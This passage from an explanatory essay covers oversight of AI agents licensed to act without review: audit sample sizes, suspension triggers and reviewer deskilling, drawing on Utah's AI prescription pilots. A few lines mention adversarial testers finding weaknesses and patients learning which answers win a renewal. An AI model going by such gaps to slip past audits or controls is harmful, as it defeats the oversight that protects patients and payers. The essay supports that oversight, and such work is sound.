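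Doctronic's agreement names the measures that determine progress, including the rate of agreement with physicians, but doesn't give the required numbers. Utah was more specific in a later pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that Nolla can move to the next stage only with 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. In the first stage, two physicians independently review every prescription.

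Even a numerical condition needs an exact definition, and someone has to choose the measure before seeing the results. Doctronic's results would fail a 95% requirement if the state counted only the first physician's opinion, but would pass if it counted agreement by either physician.

### How much a clean audit proves

Suppose auditors check *n* licensed payments at random and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

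$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of 250 cases finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 96 bad payments among the month's 8,000 licensed ones. The true number may be far lower. If it is ten, an audit of 250 cases will miss all of them 73% of the time.

An upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate takes about 3,000 clean cases, meaning audited cases in which no error is found, or a year of audits at 250 a month. If the auditors find one error among the 3,000, the bound rises to about 0.16%. If they catch only a share *r* of the errors in the cases they audit, the bound after *n* clean cases is roughly 3/(*rn*). A bound of 0.1% then takes about 4,300 clean cases at a 70% catch rate and about 22,000 at 13.6%. The larger number is nearly three months of licensed payments. Auditors should work from the original documents and call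 suppliers where necessary. If they check only the register that the gate used, they will confirm a backdated account, as the gate did.

The bound depends on the number of cases audited and hardly at all on the percentage sampled. If Doctronic's AI issued 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 500 cases, and finding no errors would put the bound at 0.6%. With 100 renewals a month, the same percentage would give five cases, and finding no errors would put the bound at 45%. A small program should therefore set a minimum number of audits as well as a percentage.

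Mixing different kinds of cases can also hide a problem. If only ten of Utah's first 250 prescriptions were for blood thinners, ten clean reviews couldn't rule out an error rate of 26% for those drugs. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each medication group lowers that figure to 1.2%, provided reviewers find no errors and miss none. A payment audit could also sample new and long-established suppliers separately.

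A team can also mislead itself by repeating an audit until the license passes. A license with a 1.2% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing an audit of 250 cases. If the team dismisses each failure as bad luck and tries again, it has about a 40% chance of at least one clean audit in ten. The team should either count all the results together or change the license before starting a new count.

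### Adversaries who arrive later

Like conformal risk control, these calculations depend on future payments resembling past ones. A fraudster who starts in July won't appear in earlier audits, and will deliberately choose payments that pass the checks. Three thousand clean cases are good evidence that accidents such as duplicate invoices are rare, but they provide little evidence about whether someone could create a false supplier that meets every condition.

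Suppose that in July a fraudster gets 40 payments of 4,900 through the gate, 196,000 in all. A random audit of 250 of that month's 8,000 licensed payments has a 72% chance of including at least one of them. Auditors who spot 70% of the fraudulent payments they review would identify at least one about 59% of the time, probably after the money had gone. A limit on the total paid to each new supplier would reduce the loss even if the auditors found nothing.

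Utah's records show the same gap between ordinary and hostile use. In a status update about three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses under adversarial use. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Patients who have learned which answers lead to a renewal aren't typical users, and reviewing typical patients' cases won't show how often such patients would succeed.

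An organization should therefore repeat its adversarial tests after launch and keep auditing even if the early audits were clean. German tax law permanently requires random selection for a similar reason.

### When to suspend a license

An organization can prepare a list of events that suspend a license or return it to an earlier stage:

| Event | Why earlier results may no longer apply | Response |
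|---|---|---|
| The agent's model changes | It may propose different payments | Go back to reading every licensed payment afterward |
| A tool or data source changes | The same field may now mean something else | Suspend until someone rechecks every condition that uses it |
| Coverage rises with no change to the rule | A check may have failed, or someone may have learned to satisfy it | Suspend the affected group and examine the extra payments |
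| The gate causes one serious false license | It will admit the same kind of case again | Suspend until the organization finds and fixes the cause |
| The gate admits a known-bad test payment | It isn't enforcing the rule | Suspend at once |
| Audits fall behind schedule | Nobody knows the current error rate | Lower the cap until the auditors catch up |

Changing the model matters less for supplier payments than for prescription renewals, because the payment conditions don't depend on the model. Going back one stage is a reasonable precaution. In Utah, the release of a renewal depends on the AI's judgment, and physicians' agreement with the old model isn't evidence about a new one. Health law scholar Michelle Mello, in commentary quoted by TechTarget, warns that once an AI system is accepted, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first faced.

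Changes to data are easier to miss. A new warehouse system might record a delivery when the truck leaves the supplier, while the old one recorded it when the goods arrived. Every licensed payment would still have a matching delivery record, but the organization would be paying for goods it had not received.

When coverage rises sharply, fewer payments need review, and the organization should find out why before relying on the extra payments that skip it. With 10,000 independent payments and 80% coverage, chance alone would usually move coverage by less than one percentage point from month to month. Real payments vary more because invoices from one supplier tend to pass or fail together, so the organization should compare the rise with changes in its own past months. A jump to 86% may have a harmless explanation, such as buyers filling in orders more carefully.

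One serious false license should be enough for a suspension, and the organization should define "serious" in advance. Serious cases might include any payment to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier, or any loss above 10,000. A duplicate payment of 40 might need only a correction to the rule. For pilots such as Nolla's, Utah requires companies to report severe adverse events within 24 hours, and after a report every case immediately returns to human review.

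When a license is suspended, people have to review the payments it covered. If it normally covers 8,000 payments a month, suspending it adds 400 hours of reading at three minutes each, and the accounts department has time for only 2,000 payments a month in total. Managers who know this will be reluctant to suspend a license. The organization can make suspension easier by deciding in advance which payments can wait, which staff can help, and how to suspend the license for one group of suppliers at a time. Any auditor should be able to suspend a license alone, but restarting it should require approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the lighter workload.

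### Keeping reviewers able to review

The plan to fall back on people also assumes that they can still do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres started using it to help find growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. But reviewers might lose more skill under a license, because it takes routine cases away from them altogether, whereas these doctors still performed every examination themselves.

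Reviewing a payment is almost entirely mental work, and mental skills may fade faster than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Most could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument.

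A license may keep payment reviewers more alert, because a larger share of the payments that still reach them are bad. But each case arrives with the condition that failed, so a reviewer who has spent two years calling suppliers about changed bank accounts may stop noticing anything else. New staff may never learn what an ordinary payment looks like.

The audits can provide some of the missing practice. The organization can mix the sampled licensed payments into the normal review queue, hide the gate's verdict, and add a few known-bad payments that it blocks from reaching the bank. New reviewers can spend their first weeks on ordinary payments. The planted payments also measure reviewers' current catch rate. If reviewers stopped 28 of 40 planted payments last year and stop 16 of 40 this year, their catch rate has fallen from 70% to 40%, and the organization needs to retrain them before relying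 on them to take over from a suspended gate.
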